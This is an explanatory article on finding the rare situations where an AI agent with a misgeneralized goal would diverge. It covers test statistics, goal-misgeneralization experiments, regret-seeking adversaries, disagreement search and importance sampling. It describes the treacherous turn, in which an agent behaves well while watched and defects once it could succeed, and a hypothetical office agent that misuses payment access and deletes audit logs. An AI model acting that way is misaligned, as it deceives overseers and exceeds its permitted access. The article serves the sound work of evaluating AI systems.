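# Finding the rare decision points where a misgeneralizing AI agent would diverge

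## What it means for an agent to diverge, and why ordinary tests miss it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as steering a car, playing a game, or reading email and editing files in an office. Developers train most modern agents by adjusting a neural network until its behavior earns a high score. Before release, they test the agent, usually by running it on a sample of ordinary cases and counting the failures. Researchers call this *naive sampling*, or Monte Carlo. It finds common faults well, but it is bad at catching an agent that behaves as intended in nearly every situation and departs from the intention in a few rare ones where doing so causes serious harm.

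### Policies, states and trajectories

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. In a modern agent, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the current situation, called the *state*, and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. The state for an aircraft collision-avoidance system can be just four numbers: the plane's altitude relative to the other aircraft, its vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time left until a possible collision. A language-model agent has a far larger state, which includes everything in the model's context (the instructions, documents and earlier steps it takes as input) and the condition of the files and tools the agent can act on.

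A *trajectory* is a whole run, from the first state and action to the last. The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* (2022) writes the probability of a trajectory as

b(s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

where b(s₁) is the chance of starting in state s₁ and T is the chance that an action in one state leads to the next. (If the policy itself picks at random, each step brings in one more factor, the chance of that action.) Score every trajectory 1 if it contains a failure and 0 if it does not, and the average score is the policy's failure probability.

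A policy's probability of failure depends on the distribution of cases it faces, so a policy that never fails on one distribution may fail constantly on another. The *test distribution* is the range of cases testers draw from and how often each one occurs.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new situation because it no longer knows what to do, or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the second kind of failure. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent trained on a reward R earns little of R in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′. In the paper's best-known example, a video-game agent had learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and kept running there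 after the coin was moved.

R′ is a *proxy goal*: pursuing it earned as much reward in training as pursuing the intended goal R, but the two goals differ elsewhere. An agent that scored well in training must have been following something that tracked R there. Besides the existence of a proxy, Langosco and colleagues name one other precondition for goal misgeneralization, a training environment varied enough to teach robust skills. They consider both conditions weak because almost any realistic task meets them. Neither guarantees that the agent learns the proxy. That depends mostly on which of the two goals is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm.

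An agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both ways of failing. It had to visit colored spheres in a certain order, and during training it could earn reward by following a partner bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a *capability failure*. When they swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and collected penalty after penalty, even though it could observe the penalties. It scored well below zero, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so its skill at following made its score worse.

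The distinction also matters for repairs. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with one learned model of the world and another of what counts as good. Improving the world model will probably fix capability failures, but if the model of what counts as good is biased, the same improvement can make the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. Experimenters therefore need to know which kind of failure they are seeing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked this by also scoring its agents on the proxy goal, which was not used in training, and on levels where the proxy and intended goals agree. An agent that does well on both tests but badly on the intended goal elsewhere has kept its skills.

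None of this requires the network to contain a goal in any deep sense. Shah and colleagues say that behavior is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, and they explicitly do not require an internal representation or a desire. By this definition, two goals can both be consistent with everything an agent has done, and there may be no answer to which one it "really" has until it reaches a state where they require different actions. Such a state is a *divergence point* if the agent's learned goal leads it to an action that the intended goal would rule out.

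### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most worrying version of this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines decades in which automated cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People naturally conclude from the data that smarter systems are safer. A project then builds a much more general AI and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. The AI cooperates more reliably as it becomes more intelligent, and the researchers let it out.

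Bostrom argues that the trend of smarter AI being safer may reverse: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." A weak AI with goals its makers would reject has reason to cooperate because resistance would fail, but it loses that reason as it grows stronger. He calls this change the *treacherous turn*, in which an agent behaves well while it is weak or watched and then misbehaves once it would succeed.

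An agent can diverge without having been deceitful from the start. Bostrom also imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, so tests that find it helpful are accurate. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably. The AI had the same proxy goal throughout, and it reached the divergence point because it became more capable.

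This argument shows that a well-behaved system could be waiting for an opportunity to act differently, but it gives no reason to think that any particular system is. It does undermine the inference from a good record to a good goal, because an agent that was waiting would produce the same record as an agent with a good goal. Ngo and colleagues describe a related but less dramatic case, in which a policy behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in its supervision only where it predicts that nobody will notice.

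### How many clean tests are enough?

Leave strategy aside for now and suppose the divergence point is merely rare. An invented example makes the numbers concrete. A company uses an AI agent for office work: it files invoices, answers suppliers and updates spreadsheets. In 1 task in 100,000 the agent comes upon working access to the company's payments with nobody supervising. In that state it misuses the access half the time, and everywhere else its work is faultless. Its failure rate is

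1/100,000 × 1/2 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million.

A tester now runs the agent on 100,000 tasks, drawn independently from the same mix it will meet in use. Each task passes without misuse with probability 0.999995, so the tester has about a 61% chance of seeing no misuse at all (0.999995^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61). If the company then runs a million tasks a day, it should expect about five misuses daily.

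A perfect record is only weak evidence that an agent is harmless. Suppose the agent is equally likely, before testing, to be this one or one that never misuses anything. The harmless agent would certainly produce a clean record, and the other would produce one 61% of the time, so a clean record lowers the probability of the bad agent only from 50% to about 38%. A theorem in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that for any limit on the number of tests and any standard for informative evidence, there is a harm rate below which a result of zero harms cannot meet the standard, however varied the prompts.

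To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs a number of tests n for which the chance of a clean record is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

With p at 5 in a million, this gives about 600,000 tests. The logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so n ≈ 3/p and p ≈ 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. Surgeons know it from *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), which recommended it for more than 30 patients, as a caution to colleagues who reported complication rates of zero. For the office agent, 100,000 tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 30 in a million,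 a limit six times the true rate.

The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. At 90%, it becomes 2.3. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact version of the bound to trained policies and finds that about 45 failure-free episodes are enough to certify a failure rate under 5% with 90% confidence. Tests can therefore rule out failure rates of a few percent without many episodes.

Driving deaths are so rare that testing whether autonomous cars cause fewer of them can take years. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a fatality to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. They report about 275 million miles for 95% confidence, which matches the rule of three (3 / 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night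 at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even this only gives an upper bound on the rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring it to within 20% would require observing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. By the same formula, the office agent would have to run about 19 million tasks. The relative error in such estimates shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of failures observed. In a simulated aircraft example in *Policy Validation*, 10,000 runs produced three collisions, so the standard error was 58% of the estimate.

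Software is easier to test than cars because a developer can run many copies at once, so running 600,000 office tasks is expensive but feasible. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities as low as one in a billion, far below 5 in a million. At that rate, the rule of three requires three billion tests without a harmful output.

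All these figures also assume that the test tasks resemble the tasks the agent meets in use. If the company later connects the agent to more of its accounts, so that unsupervised payment access turns up in 1 task in 1,000, the failure rate rises a hundredfold but the old test record does not change. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives certificates of this kind for agents on multi-step tasks, warns against reading them as unconditional safety claims, because they rest on modeling assumptions that audits do not test. A treacherous turn, in which the agent diverges only when nobody is testing it, violates the assumption that tests resemble use. The agent's failure rate on the test distribution is then zero, and no number of tests will reveal its failure rate in use.

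### Rare situations and rare draws

A second office agent might misuse something in 5 of every million runs, whatever the task. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and on rare occasions a random choice causes the misuse. The two agents fail equally often, but the first fails because it encounters a rare situation, while the second can fail in a common situation because of a rare random choice.

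The quantity that separates them is the *elicitation probability*, which Jones and colleagues define as the chance that one sampled response to a fixed query shows a given behavior. For the first agent it is 0.5 on the payment task and zero on all others. For the second it is 0.000005 everywhere. Two of the measures that Jones and colleagues build on it come out differently here. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad output when each of n queries gets a single response:

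1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. Over a million randomly drawn tasks it averages about 99% for both agents. *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at one in ten, it is 1 in 100,000 for the first agent and zero for the second.

The two agents call for different searches. Once a tester reaches the payment task, ten repetitions give a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of seeing the first agent misbehave at least once, so the difficulty lies in reaching that task. The second agent can be tested on any task, but the tester must repeat it hundreds of thousands of times or find a way to compute the small probability directly. Some experiments deliberately remove one kind of rarity. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) has the model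 always emit its top-ranked token (a word or piece of a word), which removes the randomness in sampling and leaves rarity only in the inputs.

A bare count of runs can mislead. Suppose the tester's 100,000 runs consist of 1,000 different tasks repeated 100 times each. For the second agent, that is as good as 100,000 separate tasks. For the first, the chance that the payment task is among the 1,000 is about 1%, and the repetitions don't raise it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI developers and found a similar mix of tasks and repetitions. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, with the model given 30 attempts at each. The rule of three can't be applied directly to either number, and a reported 0% with no denominator supports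 no bound.

### Finding a failure, estimating a rate, identifying a decision

Waiting for failures is slow, so researchers have looked for faster methods, which have different goals. In engineering, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines *falsification* as finding one sequence of disturbances that makes a system violate a stated requirement. It defines *failure probability estimation* as estimating how often violations occur when disturbances arise as often as they naturally would. The survey places the search for the most likely failure between these two. Other researchers look for *critical states*, in which the choice of action greatly changes the expected outcome.

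Finding one failure proves that the failure rate is above zero but gives very little other information about the rate, because a search for failures deliberately departs from the natural distribution. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe, and leave other ways of failing unexplored.

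Whether estimating a failure rate also produces examples of failures depends on the method. A method that samples failures does produce them, so *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimation can accomplish all of the engineers' tasks at once. But one can sometimes know a rate without being able to produce a single example. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Treating the code as random gives a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for any particular output, yet no feasible computation will find an input that yields it. The same could be true of an agent that misbehaves only when it sees some cryptographic signal.

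Neither observing a failure nor measuring the failure rate identifies the decision that mattered. *Policy Validation* maps the probability of collision from each state of its aircraft problem. Some of the riskiest states occur in the last seconds, when the aircraft cannot accelerate fast enough to escape. Even the optimal policy crashes from these states, so the choice of action hardly matters. A better decision would have saved the aircraft more than 20 seconds before the collision, when a crude policy has a much higher risk than the optimal one. A recording of the crash includes both moments, but it doesn't show in which one the decision mattered.

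A list of critical states also does not show how the agent will act in them. For example, unsupervised access to a company's payments is a critical state for any office agent, including one that would never take the money.

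## Situations where the intended goal and the learned goal call for different actions

If a tester can write down both the intended goal and a proxy that the agent may have learned instead, they can construct a divergence point rather than wait for one to occur by chance. They can work out where the best action for the proxy would be a bad one for the intended goal, build that situation and watch what the agent does. Engineers do something similar when they stress-test two versions of a controller against each other by looking for cases where their outputs differ.

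### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues separated the intended goal from the learned one in the game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained it on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random place within reach, and the agent generally ran past it.

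They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the training levels. Changing only 2% of the levels made the agents miss the coin far less often, and changing more helped further. An agent running through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Even the agent trained without displaced coins missed it slightly less often than that, so it had not ignored the coin entirely. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible. They also found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

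Either "go right" or "go to the end wall" could explain the agent's behavior. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of the agent had learned different proxies, so a tester who inferred its goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behavior.

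### Mazes, keys and monsters

A little variety in training does not always help much. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. Larger regions improved results in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer earned full reward in training.

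In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position could not serve as a proxy for the goal. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and training had not distinguished the two goals. A tester has to decide which action would serve the intended goal in a new state before calling the agent's action a divergence.

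A proxy can also be a useful step toward the intended goal. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

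In all these tests the experimenter changed the environment, but Shah and colleagues built a game in which the agent changes it. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, so "collect shields" was a good rule. In episodes of 200 steps it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left less time for apples. Agents trained on 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone and did not make this mistake. A test that stops too early can therefore miss a divergence point that appears only after the agent's success has changed the environment.

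The same researchers found a case in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They gave it ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns. The model was supposed to ask the user for the unknown values first. The intended goal was to ask for any missing values and then answer, and a possible proxy was to ask at least one question and then answer. These goals call for different actions only when nothing is missing. Gopher handled one and three unknowns correctly, but it asked "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2.

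### Distinguishing levels and regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines this comparison formally. A *level* is one complete setup of the environment, such as the walls of a maze, the mouse's starting square and the position of the cheese. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than C below the maximum on the intended goal. Training in non-distinguishing levels cannot discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy perfectly, because an agent that does so also gets the maximum score on the intended goal.

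The cost of acting on the proxy is the *regret*, the value that a policy π loses under the intended goal in level θ compared with the best policy for that level:

regret(π, θ) = (best possible return in θ) − (return of π in θ)

In an invented example, a mouse stands in the middle of an open five-by-five grid. Cheese one step away is worth 1, and each further step multiplies the reward by 0.9, so cheese d steps away is worth 0.9^(d−1). The proxy is "go to the top-left corner", and a mouse that follows it stays there once it arrives.

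| Position of the cheese | Best possible return | Return of the corner-seeking mouse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner, 4 steps away | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Bottom-right corner, 4 steps away | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Square just below the mouse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom-right corner, walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two middle levels separate the goals. The mouse also scores zero in the walled-off level, but so would any mouse, and a search for low scores would waste its time there. When the researchers tried adversaries that looked for low scores instead of high regret, the adversaries quickly filled up with levels worth nothing, and the agents trained on them did badly even in ordinary mazes. (Applied to single actions instead of whole policies, the same subtraction gives a measure of how critical a decision is.)

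Another mouse might visit the top-left corner and then walk to the cheese at the bottom right. It arrives after 12 steps and earns 0.9¹¹, or about 0.314, so its regret is only 0.415. If the proxy rewards only the first visit to the corner, both mice pursue it perfectly. The paper calls such levels "possibly" distinguishing because the definition compares goals, and finding out how much a particular agent loses requires testing it.

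### An adversary that looks for regret

Suppose 99% of the training levels have the cheese at the top left and 1% have it at the bottom right. The corner-seeking mouse loses about 0.007 (0.01 × 0.729) of its average return. Training that stops slightly short of perfection may never correct such a small loss.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a general version of this. The theorem assumes that all returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. If training only gets within ε of the best average return, and α is at most ε, then some policy that pursues the proxy in every level still counts as well trained. In a deployment where a share β of the levels is C-distinguishing, that policy falls short by more than βC. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not how likely this is.

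The paper's remedy is to train the agent on levels chosen by an adversary, an algorithm that picks levels where the current agent's regret is high, while the agent learns to reduce that regret. This objective is called *minimax expected regret*. If the adversary were restricted to the two kinds of level above, it would choose only those with the cheese at the bottom right for the corner-seeking mouse, and the average loss would rise from 0.007 to 0.729.

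A second theorem establishes that any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment. The deployment levels form one of the mixtures the adversary could have chosen, so regret in deployment cannot exceed the worst case. A policy that can see the whole level could act optimally in every one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy that meets the theorem's condition therefore has regret of at most ε in deployment, whatever proxy it might otherwise have learned. The guarantee weakens if the policy cannot see the whole level, because two levels may then look alike but require different actions. It also covers only the levels the adversary could have chosen.

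The proof assumes an ideal adversary, but a real one has to find the distinguishing levels first. One of the algorithms tested, *robust prioritized level replay*, keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. At each turn it either draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution and estimates the agent's regret on them, or trains the agent on levels already in the buffer. It keeps the levels with high regret and drops the others, so the agent can train many times on a rare distinguishing level that turns up once. Another algorithm, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the levels the agent has just trained on. In the main experiments, the edits could move a wall or the mouse's starting square. They could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variations on a distinguishing level that ACCEL had already found.

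The researchers compared these adversaries with *domain randomization*, which draws levels from the fixed training distribution. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels. In mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner, domain randomization produced corner-seeking agents until the share reached about 10%. It also needed about 10% in Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is evidently not a general threshold. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1%. The best combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible return, performed well in all three games even at 1 in 100,000. At that share, only about one in 390 batches of 256 new levels would contain a distinguishing level.

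That exact calculation used a graph algorithm written for these mazes, and nobody has one for most real tasks. The more realistic estimate subtracted the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return any version of the agent had achieved there. In Keys and Chests, an agent seldom earns a high return by luck in a maze with few chests, so this method underestimated how much the agent could improve on the distinguishing levels. ACCEL then did worse than domain randomization. Every adversary also became less effective as distinguishing levels became rarer, and most failed when the proportion of those levels fell below some threshold. When the researchers tested individual agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese lay, some agents still missed the cheese when it was on particular squares.

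The adversary's buffer may be as useful to an auditor as the trained agent, because the buffer collects levels where the agent loses value under the intended goal. This search needs a simulator or generator that can produce the distinguishing levels, and a reward that is still correct in them. The paper assumes both, but acknowledges that designers often get the reward wrong in such corner cases.

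### Searching for disagreement when the proxy is unknown

If nobody can name the proxy, a tester can collect several hypotheses that all fit the training data and look for inputs on which they disagree. The idea comes from *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky gave it a simple form in *Query by committee*, which trains a committee of learners on the same data and requests labels where they disagree most. *Structural query-by-committee* (2018) describes the procedure this way. The algorithm picks a random input and two random classifiers from those consistent with every label so far. It requests a label for the input if the two classifiers disagree, and otherwise tries again.

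This can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (1992), Freund, Seung and colleagues proved that the error of a two-member committee falls exponentially with the number of queries, provided that each query yields some minimum amount of information on average. Agents are harder than classifiers with two possible answers. *Structural query-by-committee* points out that when answers have many parts, two hypotheses will often differ in minor details, which leads to needless queries. Its method therefore queries an input with a probability equal to the size of the difference between the two hypotheses' answers. Two office agents may likewise word every email differently but both leave the payments alone, so a tester has to measure disagreement by its consequences.

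The hypotheses can also be goals. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues describe Alice, who is writing a reward function for an assistant that buys her flights. She penalizes price, sees the assistant choose a flight with a layover, adds a penalty for layovers, and stops when it picks the flight she wants. She has forgotten that she also dislikes overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chose one in her training examples. Many reward functions fit the choices she has approved, but they differ in how they score overnight flights.

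The method keeps a probability for each possible true reward and asks Alice to choose between proposed reward functions by looking at what each would make the assistant do. It assumes that she usually picks the better one: the chance that she picks a proposal w is proportional to

exp(β × expected true reward of the behavior that w produces)

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. The method then chooses the question with the greatest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. The subtraction removes questions that are hard to predict only because Alice would be guessing. In the example, it offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the $8 flight reveals the preference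 that she forgot to state.

In simulations with a million possible reward functions, questions chosen this way led to much better behavior in new environments than random questions did. The answers came from a simulated Alice who made mistakes at exactly the error rate built into the method, so the result does not show how well real designers would answer. The original method also included questions in which Alice set the weights of a few features directly. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, uses only choices between complete reward functions, for performance reasons.

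A committee is useless if all its members learn the same shortcut, which neural networks tend to do because training favors the simplest pattern. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) addresses this by training one network with several output heads. Each head must label the training data correctly, and on a separate set of unlabeled data from the new setting, its predictions must be as close as possible to statistically independent of the other heads' predictions. Rewarding opposite answers would not work, since a head that always contradicts another relies on the same feature. The method then has a person label the few inputs on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets them right.

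They tested this on bird photographs after removing every training picture of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so a classifier could score perfectly using only the background. On its least accurate combination of bird and background, an ordinary two-member ensemble was right 34.8% of the time. Choosing the better member afterwards raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to use the bird itself. The heads trained to disagree reached 82.4% with 16 extra labels. But on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the method reached only 55% on the worst group, while a rival method reached 81% when the researchers tuned both for that measure.

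The unlabeled pictures included birds on the wrong background, on which the heads could make different predictions. If the bird and the background pointed to different labels in only 1 input in 100,000, the heads would have to agree on nearly all the others to fit the training data, leaving almost no inputs on which training could push them to differ. The method can therefore find out which of two features a model should use, but it needs enough inputs on which those features predict different labels.

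### When the real proxy is not among the candidates

The agent may have learned a goal that is not on the list of candidates. *Activized Learning* (2011) defines the *region of disagreement* as the inputs on which at least two remaining candidates differ. A learner can safely skip asking for the correct answer outside this region, but only because one of the candidates is certain to be correct. Without that certainty, the candidates may all agree and all be wrong. Mindermann and colleagues deliberately produced this failure by making the true reward depend on combinations of features, while the inference assumed a simple weighted sum. The method ended up with high confidence in its inferred reward but still performed badly in new environments.

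However, a rough guess at the proxy is often enough. A tester who wrongly believed that the CoinRun agent had learned to reach the end wall would still have moved the coin away from the wall and seen the agent run past it. The guess only has to depart from the intended goal in some of the states where the real proxy does.

A better reply is to drop the list. If the tester can score the intended goal, any learned goal that causes harm will show up as regret in some level, and the adversaries in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* found such levels without any description of the proxy. I think this answers the objection for goals, but the same difficulty applies to situations. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels and ACCEL's edits could not move the cheese out of the corner, the adversary could not find any. When the edits could move the cheese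 freely, ACCEL prevented the failure even though the training distribution still contained no distinguishing levels. Mindermann and colleagues' method has a similar limit, since it cannot learn how much Alice cares about a feature that never appears in the training environment.

Shah and colleagues give an example that a designer probably wouldn't have listed in advance. An assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "book whatever Alice prefers" lead to the same bookings until the pandemic begins. Many other conditions stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major war, and a designer would have to think of varying each one. Shah and colleagues also consider keeping every hypothesis that fits the training data and having the agent ask a person whenever the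 hypotheses call for different actions. An agent that requires unanimity may ask far too often. If it averages the hypotheses instead, the result depends heavily on how plausible each one seemed at the start.

An agent that is waiting for a chance to misbehave has a simple proxy: behave well whenever someone is checking. In the distinguishing levels, nobody is checking. A tester can only imitate these levels, because testing is a form of checking, and the agent's regret will show only if it believes the imitation is real.

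## Rare-event sampling: estimating failures too rare to wait for

Testing an agent in a situation where two goals conflict can show that it fails there, but not how often it would fail in use. *Importance sampling* can estimate that rate. The tester draws cases from a *proposal distribution*, which is altered to make failures common, and then gives each failure less weight to correct for how rarely that case occurs in use.

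### Weighting each failure

Let P(x) be the natural probability of a case x, such as a particular office task, and let f(x) be the chance that the agent fails in it. The failure rate is the sum over all cases:

p = Σ P(x) f(x)

Let Q(x) be the probability of the same case under the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x)

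The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn from Q, where a failure in case x counts as P(x)/Q(x), its *importance weight*, instead of 1. To estimate this average, the tester draws n cases from Q, runs the agent once on each, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n.

If the tester repeated the whole procedure many times, the estimates would average exactly p, so the method is *unbiased*. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, prove this under one condition on the *support* of Q, the set of cases to which Q gives some probability. The support has to include every case that occurs naturally and in which the agent can fail. As long as it does, a bad choice of Q makes the estimate noisier but not wrong on average. The variance of the estimate is

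(1/n) × [Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x) − p²]

so the noise grows when Q gives little probability to a case where failures are common.

Recall the office agent that comes upon unsupervised payment access in 1 task in 100,000 and misuses it half the time, for a failure rate of 5 in a million. Suppose the tester builds that situation and puts it in half of 1,000 tests. Each misuse then has a weight of

(1/100,000) / (1/2) = 0.00002

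The tester should see about 250 misuses, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 5 in a million. Putting the same numbers into the variance formula gives a standard error of about 5.5% of the true rate. Naive sampling has a relative error of √((1 − p)/(pn)), so it would need about 67 million tests to reach the same precision.

The tester has to know that payment access turns up in 1 task in 100,000. If it turned up in 1 in 10,000 instead, the estimate would be ten times too low, and running more tests wouldn't correct it. The tester might get this number by counting how often the situation occurs in logs of ordinary use, which is possible even if the agent has never misbehaved in it.

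Using the payment task in all 1,000 tests would reduce the error to 3.2%. The remaining error comes from the agent's randomness, because it misuses the access only half the time. If the case determined whether the agent failed, the best proposal would be the distribution of failures, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* explains. Every weight would then equal p, and a single test would give the exact answer. But a tester can't compute those weights without knowing p, so practical methods approximate this distribution.

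### When the proposal misses the danger

Suppose instead that the tester doesn't think of payments and writes 1,000 difficult tests, none of which gives the agent access to money, and the agent passes them all. The estimated failure rate and its standard error are both zero, because the results don't vary. The tests violate the condition on support, but the tester can't tell that from the results.

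Giving every task some probability of being drawn makes the method unbiased again, but this may help little. Suppose the agent also deletes audit logs in half of the tasks that give it access to them, and that these make up another 1 in 100,000 tasks. The true failure rate is now 10 in a million. The tester still knows only about payments, and draws half of the 1,000 tests from the payment task and half from the ordinary mix. The 500 ordinary tests have only about a 0.25% chance of including a deletion. If they include none, the estimate comes out near 5 in a million, with an apparent error of 5.5%. If they include one, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate above 2,000 in a million. The average over all possible test runs is correct only because of these rare, large overestimates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models,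 calls this problem *under-coverage*.

As a partial safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running naive sampling alongside importance sampling and using the naive estimate if naive sampling finds at least several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as naive sampling alone. It protects against a bad proposal distribution when failures are fairly common, but not when they are too rare for naive sampling to find.

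Under-coverage gets worse in long tasks. If the proposal changes the probabilities at every step, the weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios for all its steps. If each step along a dangerous path is naturally 1.1 times as likely as it is under the proposal, a 100-step path has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods that adjust the proposal as they go do not scale well to such long sequences. The paper's two algorithms learn how to alter the probabilities in each state, much as a reinforcement learning agent learns which action to take.

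### Approaching failure in stages

A tester often does not know in advance which cases are dangerous. If each run has a graded score for how close it came to failing, the tester can use the scores to find the dangerous cases.

The *cross-entropy method* starts with a family of proposals with adjustable settings, such as bell curves with different centers. In each round, the tester draws cases from the current proposal, ranks them by score and keeps roughly the top tenth. The tester then adjusts the settings to fit the proposal to those cases, using importance weights to give more weight to cases that are more likely in nature. The next round draws from the new proposal, and its top tenth is closer to failure. Once a good share of the draws are failures, the tester uses the latest proposal for ordinary importance sampling. The method is named after the measure of fit it minimizes.

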